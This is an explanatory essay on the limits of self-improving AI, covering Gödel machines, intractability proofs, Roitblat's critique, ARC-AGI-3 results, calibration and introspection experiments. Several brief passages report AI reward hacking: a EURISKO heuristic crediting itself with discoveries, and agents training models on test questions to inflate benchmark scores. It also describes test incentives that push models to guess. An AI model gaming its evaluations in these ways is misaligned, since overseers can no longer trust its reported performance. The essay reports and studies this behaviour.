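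The proofs are hard to find. The initial searcher runs small programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If the programming language has 32 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 32⁻²⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The searcher may have to take about 10³⁰ steps before that program runs its first step. At a billion billion steps per second, this would take 40,000 years. Schmidhuber proves that the searcher's running time grows at the best possible rate as the proofs get harder, but this result ignores constant factors, and here the constant factor is 2¹⁰⁰. The machine may later replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after the slow one has found the first proof.

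Language models could now give the searcher a far better start. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI run that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean. Even a very good prover, however, needs a precise statement to prove. Such a statement can be written for a change that gives the same answers in less time, since the proof needs only facts about the code and the hardware. But adding artificial rain to the bird classifier's training clips helps only if the microphones will record rain, so the axioms would have to describe the weather on the reserve, at least as probabilities. The axioms could also be wrong. If they assume that the volunteers' labels are correct, and some volunteers have labelled willow tits as marsh tits, the machine can prove that it is useful to repeat that mistake.

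Another limit would remain even with unlimited time. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A full Gödel machine, which no one has built, may therefore have to pass over some useful rewrites because it can never prove that they are useful. Schmidhuber is not worried by this, because where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers routinely adopt changes that do well in tests without proving that they are improvements, and the Darwin Gödel Machine does the same. Relying on tests instead of proofs avoids the limit set by incompleteness, but test results can be misleading.

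### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a more direct challenge. It claims to prove that learning human-like intelligence from data is *intractable*, meaning that the resources needed grow explosively with the size of the problem. For example, if each additional bit doubles the work, 20 bits take about a million steps and 100 bits take about 10³⁰.

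They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many perfect examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no larger than her computer can hold, that behaves slightly more like a person than chance would:

P( A(s) is something a person might do in situation s ) ≥ chance + ε(n)

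Here n is the length of the description of a situation, and ε(n) may shrink as n grows, though not too fast. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 10 of them, a random guess has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and A has to do only a little better. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time. She may use any method, including a learner that rewrites itself, so if the proof applied to human behaviour, self-improvement could not overcome the limit.

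The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether a small, fast program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, on the usual assumption that there is no fast method for the large class of problems that computer scientists call NP-hard. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it the labelled strings, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and repeat this several times. If the best program beat chance, a perfect predictor would exist, and otherwise it would not. Her method would solve an intractable problem quickly, so it can't exist.

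Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that near-future AI systems will be "decoys" that look human-like only in undemanding tests. They conclude the same about single abilities such as language and reasoning.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof is flawed because it changes what the data are. The task is described as learning from human behaviour, but the proof allows data from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including sources that have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case it would not solve that problem and there would be no contradiction.

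Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to image classification. Nothing in the proof is specific to human behaviour, so one could replace that behaviour with the labels of ImageNet photographs and "prove" that no machine can learn to classify them, which machines have done for years. The same argument would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. A similar mistake would be to assume that a particular problem is hard because it belongs to a class that is hard in general. Finding yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of conditions is intractable in general, but it is easy when each condition involves only two of the values.

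Dr Ingenia's data are cleaner than real data, but her method has to cope with every source that a computer can sample, and a real method doesn't. So we also can't assume that her task is easier than any real one, or that the result is a lower bound on the real difficulty.

One could try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that is hard to learn. For instance, people can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and nobody can learn to predict the result without the key. But people can't predict it either, so a machine that fails at this is no less human-like. Guerzhoy adds that people usually work through long procedures on paper, and learning is much easier when the learner sees the steps. A valid proof would need a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and interesting. It would also have to account for the assumptions built into particular learners. Networks designed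 for images learn easily from photographs because their structure suits photographs, although no structure suits every possible source of data.

Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof but, as he says himself, doesn't prove the opposite. Human behaviour could still be too hard to learn for some reason that nobody has found. Existing systems give some evidence against this, at least for text. Dr Ingenia only has to predict human behaviour in a situation better than chance, and language models do far better than chance at predicting what a person writes next. This can't refute a claim about how difficulty grows with n, but it makes it hard to maintain that present systems miss even her low standard.

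### All possible problems and the problems the world poses

No-free-lunch and the intractability proof share a weakness as arguments against general intelligence. No-free-lunch applies to learners that must cope with every labelling, and the intractability proof applies to learners that must cope with every source of data a computer can sample, but no person could do these things either. Wang and colleagues' theorem also requires success on every source, so a system can lose the theorem's guarantee and still learn birdsong. A proof that machines can't learn what people learn would need a mathematical description of the problems people face. Nobody has such a description, and without one it is also hard to prove that machines can succeed.

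In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue from the actual world. They hold that people and their surroundings are complex systems whose past is an unreliable guide to their future, and that no model we can build captures how such systems behave. They also dismiss rising benchmark scores because of leaked test data, badly made tests and training aimed at the tests. These are real problems, and the Fable 5 runs are an example. But people also act sensibly in a world they can't model accurately. A farmer who can't predict next month's weather still knows roughly when to sow. For their argument to hold, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that machines need a more accurate model than people do.

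If two possibilities would produce exactly the same data, no learner can tell from that data which is true, however often it rewrites itself. So the bird classifier could not learn to name the willow tits correctly through self-improvement alone. It would need a recording from someone who can identify them.

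## Whether solving set problems better can lead to general intelligence

Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist, argues in his 2020 book *Algorithms Are Not Enough* that AI systems only solve problems that someone has already set up, and that getting better at this will not make them generally intelligent. Noticing a problem and working out how to pose it are different from solving it. For example, before the volunteers can ask an expert about the willow tits, one of them has to suspect that the labels are wrong, and the bird classifier's scores would give her no reason to.

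### Roitblat's argument

His argument has four steps:

1. Current AI methods adjust numbers within a representation of a problem, and people supply the representation.
2. A general intelligence must also deal with ill-defined problems, for which it has to create the representation itself.
3. Adjusting numbers within a representation cannot produce a new one.
4. Therefore, better ways of adjusting numbers are not enough for general intelligence.

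A representation in this sense includes everything that turns a situation into a problem a computer can work on, not only the list of numbers that an encoder produces. For the bird classifier, people chose the spectrogram as the input, the ten possible answers and the design of the network that connects the input to the answers.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, borrows a formula from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos:

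learning = representation + evaluation + optimisation

In his view, people provide the representation and the evaluation, and the machine does only the optimisation. He lists seventeen human contributions to generative AI, including the number of layers, the training task, the choice of problems and "temperature and other meta-parameters" (his term for hyperparameters). He lists only one machine contribution, the adjustment of parameters by gradient descent. He calls the human share *anthropogenic debt*, and thinks a system must overcome this debt before it can be generally intelligent.

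Chess is a well-structured problem, with known positions, legal moves and a clear end. Suppose instead that a nature reserve has lost half its willow tits in ten years. Its volunteers could treat this as a problem of nest sites, food or competition from other birds, or they could suspect that the counts are wrong. Whatever they try, they may not know for years whether it worked. Roitblat calls such problems ill-structured and says that AI handles them only after a person has simplified them.

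Roitblat gives the example of Bongard problems, in which the solver sees two groups of six drawings and has to say what distinguishes them. In 2018 Sergii Kharagorgiev got a neural network to solve some of them, but only after he had trained it on a million images made from 24 basic shapes and replaced the open question with a choice between two pictures. Roitblat concludes that most of the intelligence in the system was Kharagorgiev's.

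*Insight problems* need a new way of looking at the question. For example, 32 dominoes exactly cover a chequered board with 32 red and 32 black squares. If someone cuts off two opposite corners, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? They cannot, because every domino covers one red and one black square, and opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The same reasoning works for a larger board. A program that tried one arrangement after another would have to start again for the larger board, and there are more than 12 million arrangements for the complete 64-square board alone.

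Most machine learning depends on being able to tell whether a step has brought the answer closer, which the solver of an insight problem often can't do. Roitblat accepts that a language model can repeat the argument about colours, which appears widely on the web, but says it could not solve an insight problem that nobody had solved before.

Roitblat doesn't expect better learning methods to change this. TechTalks' *Why AI can't solve unknown problems*, a 2021 review of the book, quotes his view that self-supervised learning and similar ideas make more powerful problem solvers but still work "within a pre-structured space". In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, he also says that improvements in machine intelligence will not become a runaway process. He considers general intelligence possible but thinks it needs inventions that nobody can predict.

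### How much of the representation people supply

The list of seventeen was out of date when it appeared, because search programs were already choosing layers, connections and learning rates. AI systems have since found a reinforcement-learning rule, written their own practice questions and rewritten training code. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote in October 2025 that the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

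Roitblat could answer that people still designed the space in which each of these searches took place, so the systems still depend on people, only one level up. This is the same regress as in Liu's argument about AutoML, and it has the same weakness. The more a space contains, the less its designer has decided. The space of all computer programs contains every representation a computer can use, so whoever chooses it has decided very little. But it is then difficult to find anything useful in so large a space.

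Roitblat also denies that neural networks learn their own representations. In a passage that TechTalks quotes from the book, he argues that a network's structure determines what representations it can derive from its inputs. That is true, but the structure doesn't determine which of those representations the network will learn. The orbit-predicting transformers came to represent either ellipses or forces, depending on how many past positions they received. People chose that number, but language models formed a map of the world from place names without anyone specifying that they should.

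A system with a fixed structure may still learn new ways of thinking. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, points out that people can't picture four-dimensional objects, yet they learn to calculate with them and predict their properties. If a system had to design its own structure to be generally intelligent, people wouldn't qualify, since they didn't design their brains.

The claim that adjusting numbers can't lead to a new representation has also weakened. The domino puzzle becomes a well-structured problem if the task is to find a proof, because a proof checker will accept any valid proof, including the argument about colours. A blind search would be very unlikely to find that argument, but a language model can suggest promising ones, and training improves its suggestions. In 2019 Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere published another short proof, which does not count colours and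 is much easier for a program to construct.

OpenAI's machine-written mathematical manuscripts are harder to reconcile with the view that models only report known solutions, even if some of the results turn out to contain errors. But mathematics is a favourable case because its problems can be stated precisely and their solutions checked exactly, which isn't true of the problem of the missing willow tits.

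### EURISKO and the bootstrap fallacy

Hall describes a common view in AI that it is a mistake, known as the *bootstrap fallacy*, to think a machine can improve itself without limit. This view rests on decades of experience with programs that learned for a while and then stalled. The best-known examples are AM and EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s.

AM looked for interesting mathematics. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, wrote them as short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, and made new concepts by changing the code. One piece tested whether two lists were equal:

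equal(A, B) = first items are equal, and equal(rest of A, rest of B)

If AM deletes the condition about the first items, the code tests only whether the lists have the same length. This is a step from lists to numbers, and AM went on to find prime numbers. Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained that AM had worked because small changes to Lisp code often produce meaningful mathematics. As AM's concepts moved further from the basic operations of Lisp, more and more of the changes produced nonsense. This is good evidence for Roitblat's argument, since AM's success depended largely on the choice of Lisp, and AM could not replace Lisp when it stopped helping.

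EURISKO could also change its *heuristics*, the rules of thumb it used to choose what to try next, which are part of φ in the two equations for learner and improver. It designed a fleet that won the American championship of a space-battle game in 1981, and it won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat went through its results about every twelve hours and removed heuristics he considered bad, and he claimed 60 per cent of the credit for the first win. One heuristic earned a top rating by adding its own name to the list of creators of valuable discoveries, an early case of reward hacking.

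Hall also discusses a theoretical reason for such ceilings. Every learner needs an *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some explanations to others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and a weak one makes it too slow for all but small problems. So any learner fast enough to be useful would seem to be limited in what it can learn.

Hall answers with the example of the scientific community. Each scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, and often the wrong bias, but their biases differ, and over time the community can find one that suits the problem. There is no obvious limit to what the community can learn. Hall argues that if a machine could match one human scientist, a group of such machines could do what the scientific community does.

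This shows that a group of limited learners need not share its members' limits. It doesn't show how a weaker system could reach the human level, because Hall starts with machines that are already at that level. The members of the community also test their ideas on the world, so they don't improve by thought alone.

Past failures, on the other hand, are weak evidence about later systems. Hall relied on them in 2007 when he predicted that early human-level AI would work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because automatic programming was among the least developed parts of AI. Programming has since become one of the things AI does best. Self-improvement loops still often stall, and R-Zero, for example, declined after three rounds. But Bailey and colleagues' proof-writing model was still improving long after other loops had stopped.

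### Searching for problems as well as solutions

If people limit a system by choosing its problems, a program could search for problems as well as solutions. In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed *AI-generating algorithms*, which would learn the network's design and learning rule and also generate the environments in which agents learn. He modeled them on evolution, which produced human intelligence without anyone choosing the problems.

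Clune and colleagues had just tried the part about environments in a system called POET. It starts with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground and then repeats these steps:

1. Change an existing course slightly, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump.
2. Keep the new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.
3. Train a walker on each course.
4. Test walkers on one another's courses, and move a walker if it does better than the one already there.

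POET produced walkers that could cross some very rough courses. New walkers trained directly on those courses failed, and so did walkers trained on a planned series of gradually harder courses. POET's walkers had benefited from practice on other courses that nobody would have chosen as preparation. This matters for insight problems, where getting closer to the goal is a poor guide to finding the solution. POET doesn't rely on that guide, because it collects skills without selecting them for a particular future use.

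POET could only make courses from obstacles that people had defined. OMNI-EPIC, a system from 2024, removes much of this restriction by having a language model write the code for new environments, including the test for success. A language model also judges whether each new task is interesting, based on what it learned from human writing, so the system's choice of problems still depends on people's sense of what is worth doing.

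No one knows whether such a search can go on indefinitely. Hall remarks that if evolution had worked like AM, it should have stalled at single-celled life, because the number of possible changes grows with the complexity of the organism. It didn't stall, so evolution must have some way of keeping the search manageable, which programmers might be able to copy. For now, people still have to keep the search manageable themselves. Lehman (2025) comments on the reinforcement-learning rule that Oh and colleagues found by machine. He considers the new search space the main conceptual advance and sees no sign that AI design can soon do without human guidance.

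### A reward for designing learners

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind conjectured that a sufficiently good reinforcement learner would develop every ability that its environment repeatedly rewards, and so could become generally intelligent. Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, replies that a general intelligence must be able to design reinforcement learners, since people can, and asks whether any environment would reward an agent for doing so.

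It isn't enough to test one ability at a time. If an agent learns chess, the next question is whether it can design an agent that learns chess, then whether it can design an agent that designs one, and so on without end. Alexander therefore imagines an environment that rewards the design of good learners in general. It works as follows:

1. The environment picks a random number *k*.
2. The parent agent has exactly *k* keystrokes to write the code of a child agent, with a proof that the code always produces an action and never gets stuck.
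3. A function *f* measures how good the child is.
4. The parent receives that number as its reward, or −1 if the code or the proof is invalid.

Fixing the number of keystrokes stops the parent from earning more by writing a simple child repeatedly than by writing a better one. Suppose a child worth 1 takes 10 keystrokes to write and a child worth 2 takes 100. A parent that could choose the length would write the simple child ten times and earn 10, instead of writing the better one and earning 2. Rewarding the parent for typing out one particular agent would not work either, because copying an agent doesn't require the ingenuity needed to design one.

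This requires a satisfactory *f*, which nobody has. Legg and Hutter's score would be a candidate, but it isn't computable. Alexander suggests trying computable approximations, though he doubts today's agents would achieve anything dramatic with them.

The answer to his question now seems to be yes for a narrow *f*, because researchers could reward an agent with the PostTrainBench score of the model it trains. But a parent with a narrow *f* learns to produce children that are good at *f* by whatever means, and some Fable 5 agents did this by training their models on the test questions. A general *f* would require a measure of general intelligence.

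### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet proposed such a measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), based on his view of intelligence as efficient learning. In simplified form, for tasks on which the system reaches a given level of skill,

intelligence = average of [ difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience) ]

Suppose two classifiers start with the same knowledge and learn to identify the birds of a new region with 90 per cent accuracy, but one needs 4,000 clips and the other needs 50. The one that needs 50 is more intelligent by this definition. A third classifier, with recordings of all the region's birds already built in, needs no clips, but its accuracy shows little intelligence because it comes from prior knowledge.

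The formula takes Roitblat's complaint into account, since whatever people build into a system makes the denominator larger. It also makes intelligence a matter of degree, so a system can be more intelligent than its predecessor and still depend heavily on what its designers built in. In practice, though, nobody can measure a large language model's prior knowledge exactly.

Two years earlier, in the essay that Yudkowsky answered, Chollet had argued that intelligence also depends on its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and children who grow up without human culture don't develop normal human abilities. He concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little, because the environment is what limits intelligence. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over the world.

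In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but he says we can't tell from this how much it needs. If an AI needed only three days to learn to control an octopus's body, its dependence on experience would hardly matter. He adds that people can function on the Moon, though evolution never prepared them for it. He also argues that we can learn little from people with high IQs about what minds of other designs could do, because all human brains are nearly alike, just as we can't learn from the cleverest chimpanzee whether any animal can build a rocket.

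His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017 that learned Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He sees no sharp line between the problem it solved and the broader problems people solve, and asks why a later system could not learn scientific reasoning in the same way.

Roitblat's distinction is one place to draw that line. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can simulate millions of games. A program learning how to bring back willow tits would have to wait until the next breeding season to see whether new nest boxes had helped, and even then a mild winter might explain the result. Yudkowsky is right that the dependence on surroundings sets no fixed limit, but it does determine how fast a system can learn to solve problems that nobody can simulate.

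### ARC-AGI as a test

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need little knowledge beyond simple ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so a high score should reflect learning rather than memory.

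Roitblat says a model could solve the puzzles without any reasoning of its own if people generated possible puzzles and labelled each with its rule, because the model could then look up the answer. There are 10⁹⁰⁰ ways to colour a full-size grid, so people could label only a tiny sample, but that might be enough if the hidden test puzzles resembled it. Competitors have trained models on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

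More generally, he argues that nobody can infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it did. This is logically correct, but a test can still make one explanation more likely than another, because a system that has only memorised patterns should do badly on problems of a new kind.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is such a test. It consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to find out by trying what the controls do, what the rules are and even what the goal is, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation reports these results on games it has kept from the public:

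| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

In March these results would have supported Roitblat, because models that did very well on problems with a stated goal could do almost nothing when they had to find the goal themselves. Six months later, a system built on the same general approach could find the goal in most games. Further training and better software were apparently enough, without the unpredictable inventions that Roitblat thinks necessary.

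The last two rows show results for the same model on the same day. The 37-point difference comes from the harness, particularly features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context during a long game. The Next Web made this point in September 2026 in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Roitblat could fairly count these features as a human contribution, though they may do no more for the model than a good notebook does for a person. The standard harness still gives the better comparison with earlier models, and even there the score rose from almost nothing to 62.7 per cent.

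The scores are weaker evidence of intelligence as Chollet defines it, because they measure how efficiently a system learns within a game but leave out the experience it brings from training. A large language model has been trained on far more text than a person who solves the same game has read. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is a general intelligence. In December 2024, after an earlier OpenAI model did well on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer think of tasks that are easy for them but hard for AI. By that standard, no single score can settle whether general intelligence has arrived, though it is significant that ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly unsolved to nearly solved within six months.

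The games are also less open than they look. The player doesn't know the goal, but the designers do, and the game registers when the player reaches it. The system has to discover a structure that is already there, while a volunteer who wonders why willow tits are disappearing can't count on finding such a structure.

This narrows Roitblat's argument. Machines can create useful representations and do more and more of what he reserved for people, so we can no longer safely say that better optimisation can't lead to general intelligence. But optimisation requires an evaluator. A language model can already suggest a dozen ways to look at the decline of the willow tits, and some may be better than the volunteers' own. Nobody has a reliable way to score these suggestions, so it is hard to train a model to make better ones.

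## Whether these systems can reflect on their own learning

People often have no score for their ideas either. A volunteer who has put up nest boxes for two summers without helping the willow tits may decide that she has misunderstood the problem and spend the third summer studying what the birds eat. She has judged her own knowledge, noticed that a method was failing and changed what she would learn next. Researchers can test a machine for each of these abilities separately, and for the ability to report what is happening inside it.

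| Ability | A possible test | What the bird classifier would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what it knows | Compare its confidence with how often it is right | Be right on 70 per cent of the clips where its confidence is 0.7 |
| Reporting its internal states | Change something inside it and see whether its report changes | Say whether it relied on the song or on background noise |
| Noticing that a method is failing | Give it a method that can't work and see whether it stops | Stop trying learning rates when the labels are at fault |
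| Changing how it learns | Compare its learning before and after the change | Check the weather in each batch of recordings before training |

None of these tests settles whether a system is conscious.

### Reflection built in from outside

Psychologists call thinking about one's own thinking *metacognition*. *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the idea to self-improving agents and divides it into three components. *Metacognitive knowledge* is the agent's knowledge of its own abilities, the demands of a task and the available ways of learning. *Metacognitive planning* is choosing what to learn next and how. *Metacognitive evaluation* is tracking progress and judging whether the plan worked, so that the next plan can be better.

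Every self-improving system needs these jobs done, but it need not do them itself. Liu and van der Schaar call the reflection *extrinsic* if a fixed procedure designed by people does it, and *intrinsic* if the agent does. People write the original program in both cases, so the distinction depends on whether the fixed procedure or the agent makes the decisions during learning.

STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, is almost entirely extrinsic because the model never assesses its progress. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the building game Minecraft, does keep track of what it can do. It stores each new skill as a Python function and picks its next task based on its current abilities. It performed better when it chose its own tasks than when it followed a curriculum designed by experts. But it learns every skill by the same procedure and never considers a different one.

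Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed learning procedures to fail when the kind of task changes or when the agent improves beyond the point where the procedure is useful. For example, STaR's filter works only with answers it can check, so it is little help in teaching a robot fine finger movements. Similarly, a model's checks on its own answers can stop helping after a few rounds of training. They found "few, if any" systems that revise how they learn in response to such changes.

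The word "require" in Liu and van der Schaar's title is stronger than this evidence supports. Voyager shows that an agent can be good at choosing what to learn, but its way of learning never changed. Bailey and colleagues' proof-writing model kept improving for 200 rounds under rules it could not revise, though it stayed within one subject and had an exact checker. Liu and van der Schaar ask for systematic comparisons, and they don't want to leave everything to the agent because it could get stuck in an unproductive loop or drift away from what people need.

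Some later systems come closer to intrinsic reflection. Shi and colleagues' meta agent changed the goal of the next round of training, although people had told it which score to trust. Hyperagents can edit the code they use to modify themselves. But post-training agents seldom change strategy, even when their scores stay near zero.

### A controller for learning

Dupoux and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI models with animals, including humans. They find that the models lack the ability to choose their own training data, switch between ways of learning, and sense their own performance. A toddler with a new toy may try things at random, copy another child or follow an instruction, and can switch between these without help. Engineers decide when an AI model learns from text and when it learns from rewards, and its parameters usually stop changing once it is released.

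They propose an architecture with three parts. System A learns by observing, as in self-supervised learning, and System B learns by acting, as in reinforcement learning. System M is a controller that decides which of the two is active and where its data come from. It never handles the images or sounds themselves. It receives a few summary signals, such as prediction error and uncertainty, and responds by opening and closing connections. In a robot that records birds, this might work as follows:

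1. System A's predictions get worse in one corner of the wood.
2. System M has System B steer the robot there.
3. System M switches System A to learning and saves the recordings in memory.
4. At night System M disconnects the microphones and replays the day's recordings to System A.

People would not write System M's rules by hand. An outer loop would find them by a process modelled on evolution. If *g* stands for a system's genes, then

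A(0), B(0), M = Init(g)

A(i+1), B(i+1) = Update(M, A(i), B(i), environment)

and the outer loop looks for the *g* that gives the lowest loss over the system's whole life. People supply only the environments and the loss. The difficulty is that a whole life provides just one measurement of *g*, and Dupoux and colleagues expect the search to need millions of simulated lives. Their proposal is a blueprint, and they think that fully autonomous learning of broad scope is probably decades away.

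System M has no index *i* because it stays the same throughout a life. The system could therefore switch between ways of learning but could not revise its rules for switching, the kind of revision Liu and van der Schaar want. Dupoux and colleagues answer that people may have a fixed controller too. They argue that such a controller can still use teachers and imagined events, so it would not prevent anyone from learning how to study.

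The claim that released models learn "essentially nothing" is too strong for agents that keep notes and write tools for later use. Experiments can check the claim that models can't sense their own performance.

### Confidence and accuracy

A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate

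calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × | accuracy − average confidence |

Suppose the bird classifier assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 60 clips and gets 48 right, and assigns 0.6 to another 40 clips and gets 24 right. Its accuracy is 0.8 in the first group and 0.6 in the second. Weighting the gap between confidence and accuracy by each group's share of the clips gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

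In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had language models answer questions and then estimate the probability that their answers were right. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The team also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of questions, but the probabilities were less accurate.

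Post-training can damage calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration error on a multiple-choice test was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards. Post-training can also change how often a model admits that it doesn't know. In a 2025 comparison by OpenAI on short factual questions, o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. The two models knew about the same amount, but o4-mini guessed far more often. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI blame tests that give no credit for "I don't know", because a model trained for such tests scores better by guessing.

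Good calibration is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A classifier that gives every clip a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60 per cent of the time has a calibration error of zero, yet its confidence scores don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Even a model whose scores do distinguish them might be responding to the difficulty of the question rather than assessing its own knowledge. If it has learned that questions about obscure villages are hard, it can lower its confidence whenever a village comes up. People also often judge whether they will remember something by how familiar it feels.

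### Inserting a concept into a model

To find out whether a model has access to its own internal states, researchers can change a state directly and see whether the model's report changes. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic first published such experiments in 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes how he recorded a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text, when he asked it to talk about a certain word, such as "dust". Subtracting the average activations for other words left a list of numbers *v* that represents dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added *v* to the activations at one layer:

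h′ = h + α × v

Here *h* is the original activations and α is the strength of the injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before it named the word, and then named the right one. Without the first requirement, the model could have started talking about dust and worked out the answer from its own words.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported detecting one. To check whether the injections just made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also tried them with unrelated questions to which the answer is no. The model did not say yes more often. Some failed answers still showed the injection's influence. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

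In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a response from Opus 4.1 where it made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model said it had meant the word. The text was the same both times, so the model's reply must have depended on the earlier activations.

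Lindsey's definition of introspection also requires the model to represent a state as its own before describing it. He does not claim to have shown this directly.

### What the models detect

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment by injecting 821 concepts into two very large open models. With injection at the layer where detection worked best, Qwen3-235B reported it in 54 per cent of coherent answers. At the layer where naming worked best, the model named the right concept in only 14 per cent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 per cent were "apple". If the model could partly read the concept, its wrong guesses should resemble that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is.

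Some of the yes answers are also suspect. At one of the better settings, Qwen answered yes in 29 per cent of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought more often than it gave either of these answers, so such errors explain only part of the effect.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a model had more access to the content of injected concepts. They injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which almost always denied that this had happened. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With nine possible concepts,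 its responses carried 1.05 bits of information about which one had been injected, compared with 3.17 bits for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection makes a model more likely to mention the concept anyway, which is hard to distinguish from recognising it.

The most direct challenge is *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), which added trials without any injection in which the prompt stated that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both done well in Lindsey's version of the test, often classified this as an injected thought. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection. So these models may detect only that something is odd, and not whether it comes from the text or from a change to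 their activations.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models appear to read their own activations without any injection. In one, a model is given sentences with labels derived from its own activations and must predict the labels of new sentences. A simple classifier given only the words, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well. In a similar test with three possible labels, Gemma-3-27B was right 48 per cent of the time, while a classifier given only two names, such as France and Rome, was right 57 per cent of the time. Success at such tasks is therefore not evidence that a model can read its own activations.

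These results don't show that models lack such access. Singh and colleagues could not run their tests on Claude, and they accept that detecting an injection takes more than reading the prompt. They still question how the detection works. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too large and be right every time, without representing its own state in any richer sense.

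### Representations that a model can put into words

In July 2026 Anthropic published a study of which internal representations a model can talk about. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns of activation that make the model more likely to say a certain word at some later point. For each layer they calculated

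J = average of ∂(activations at the last layer) / ∂(activations at this layer)

over a thousand texts. *J* shows how a small change at this layer usually affects the last layer, where the model picks its words. Combining it with the table that turns the last layer into word scores gives one direction in the activations for every word. The researchers call the points that a few of these directions can make up the *J-space*.

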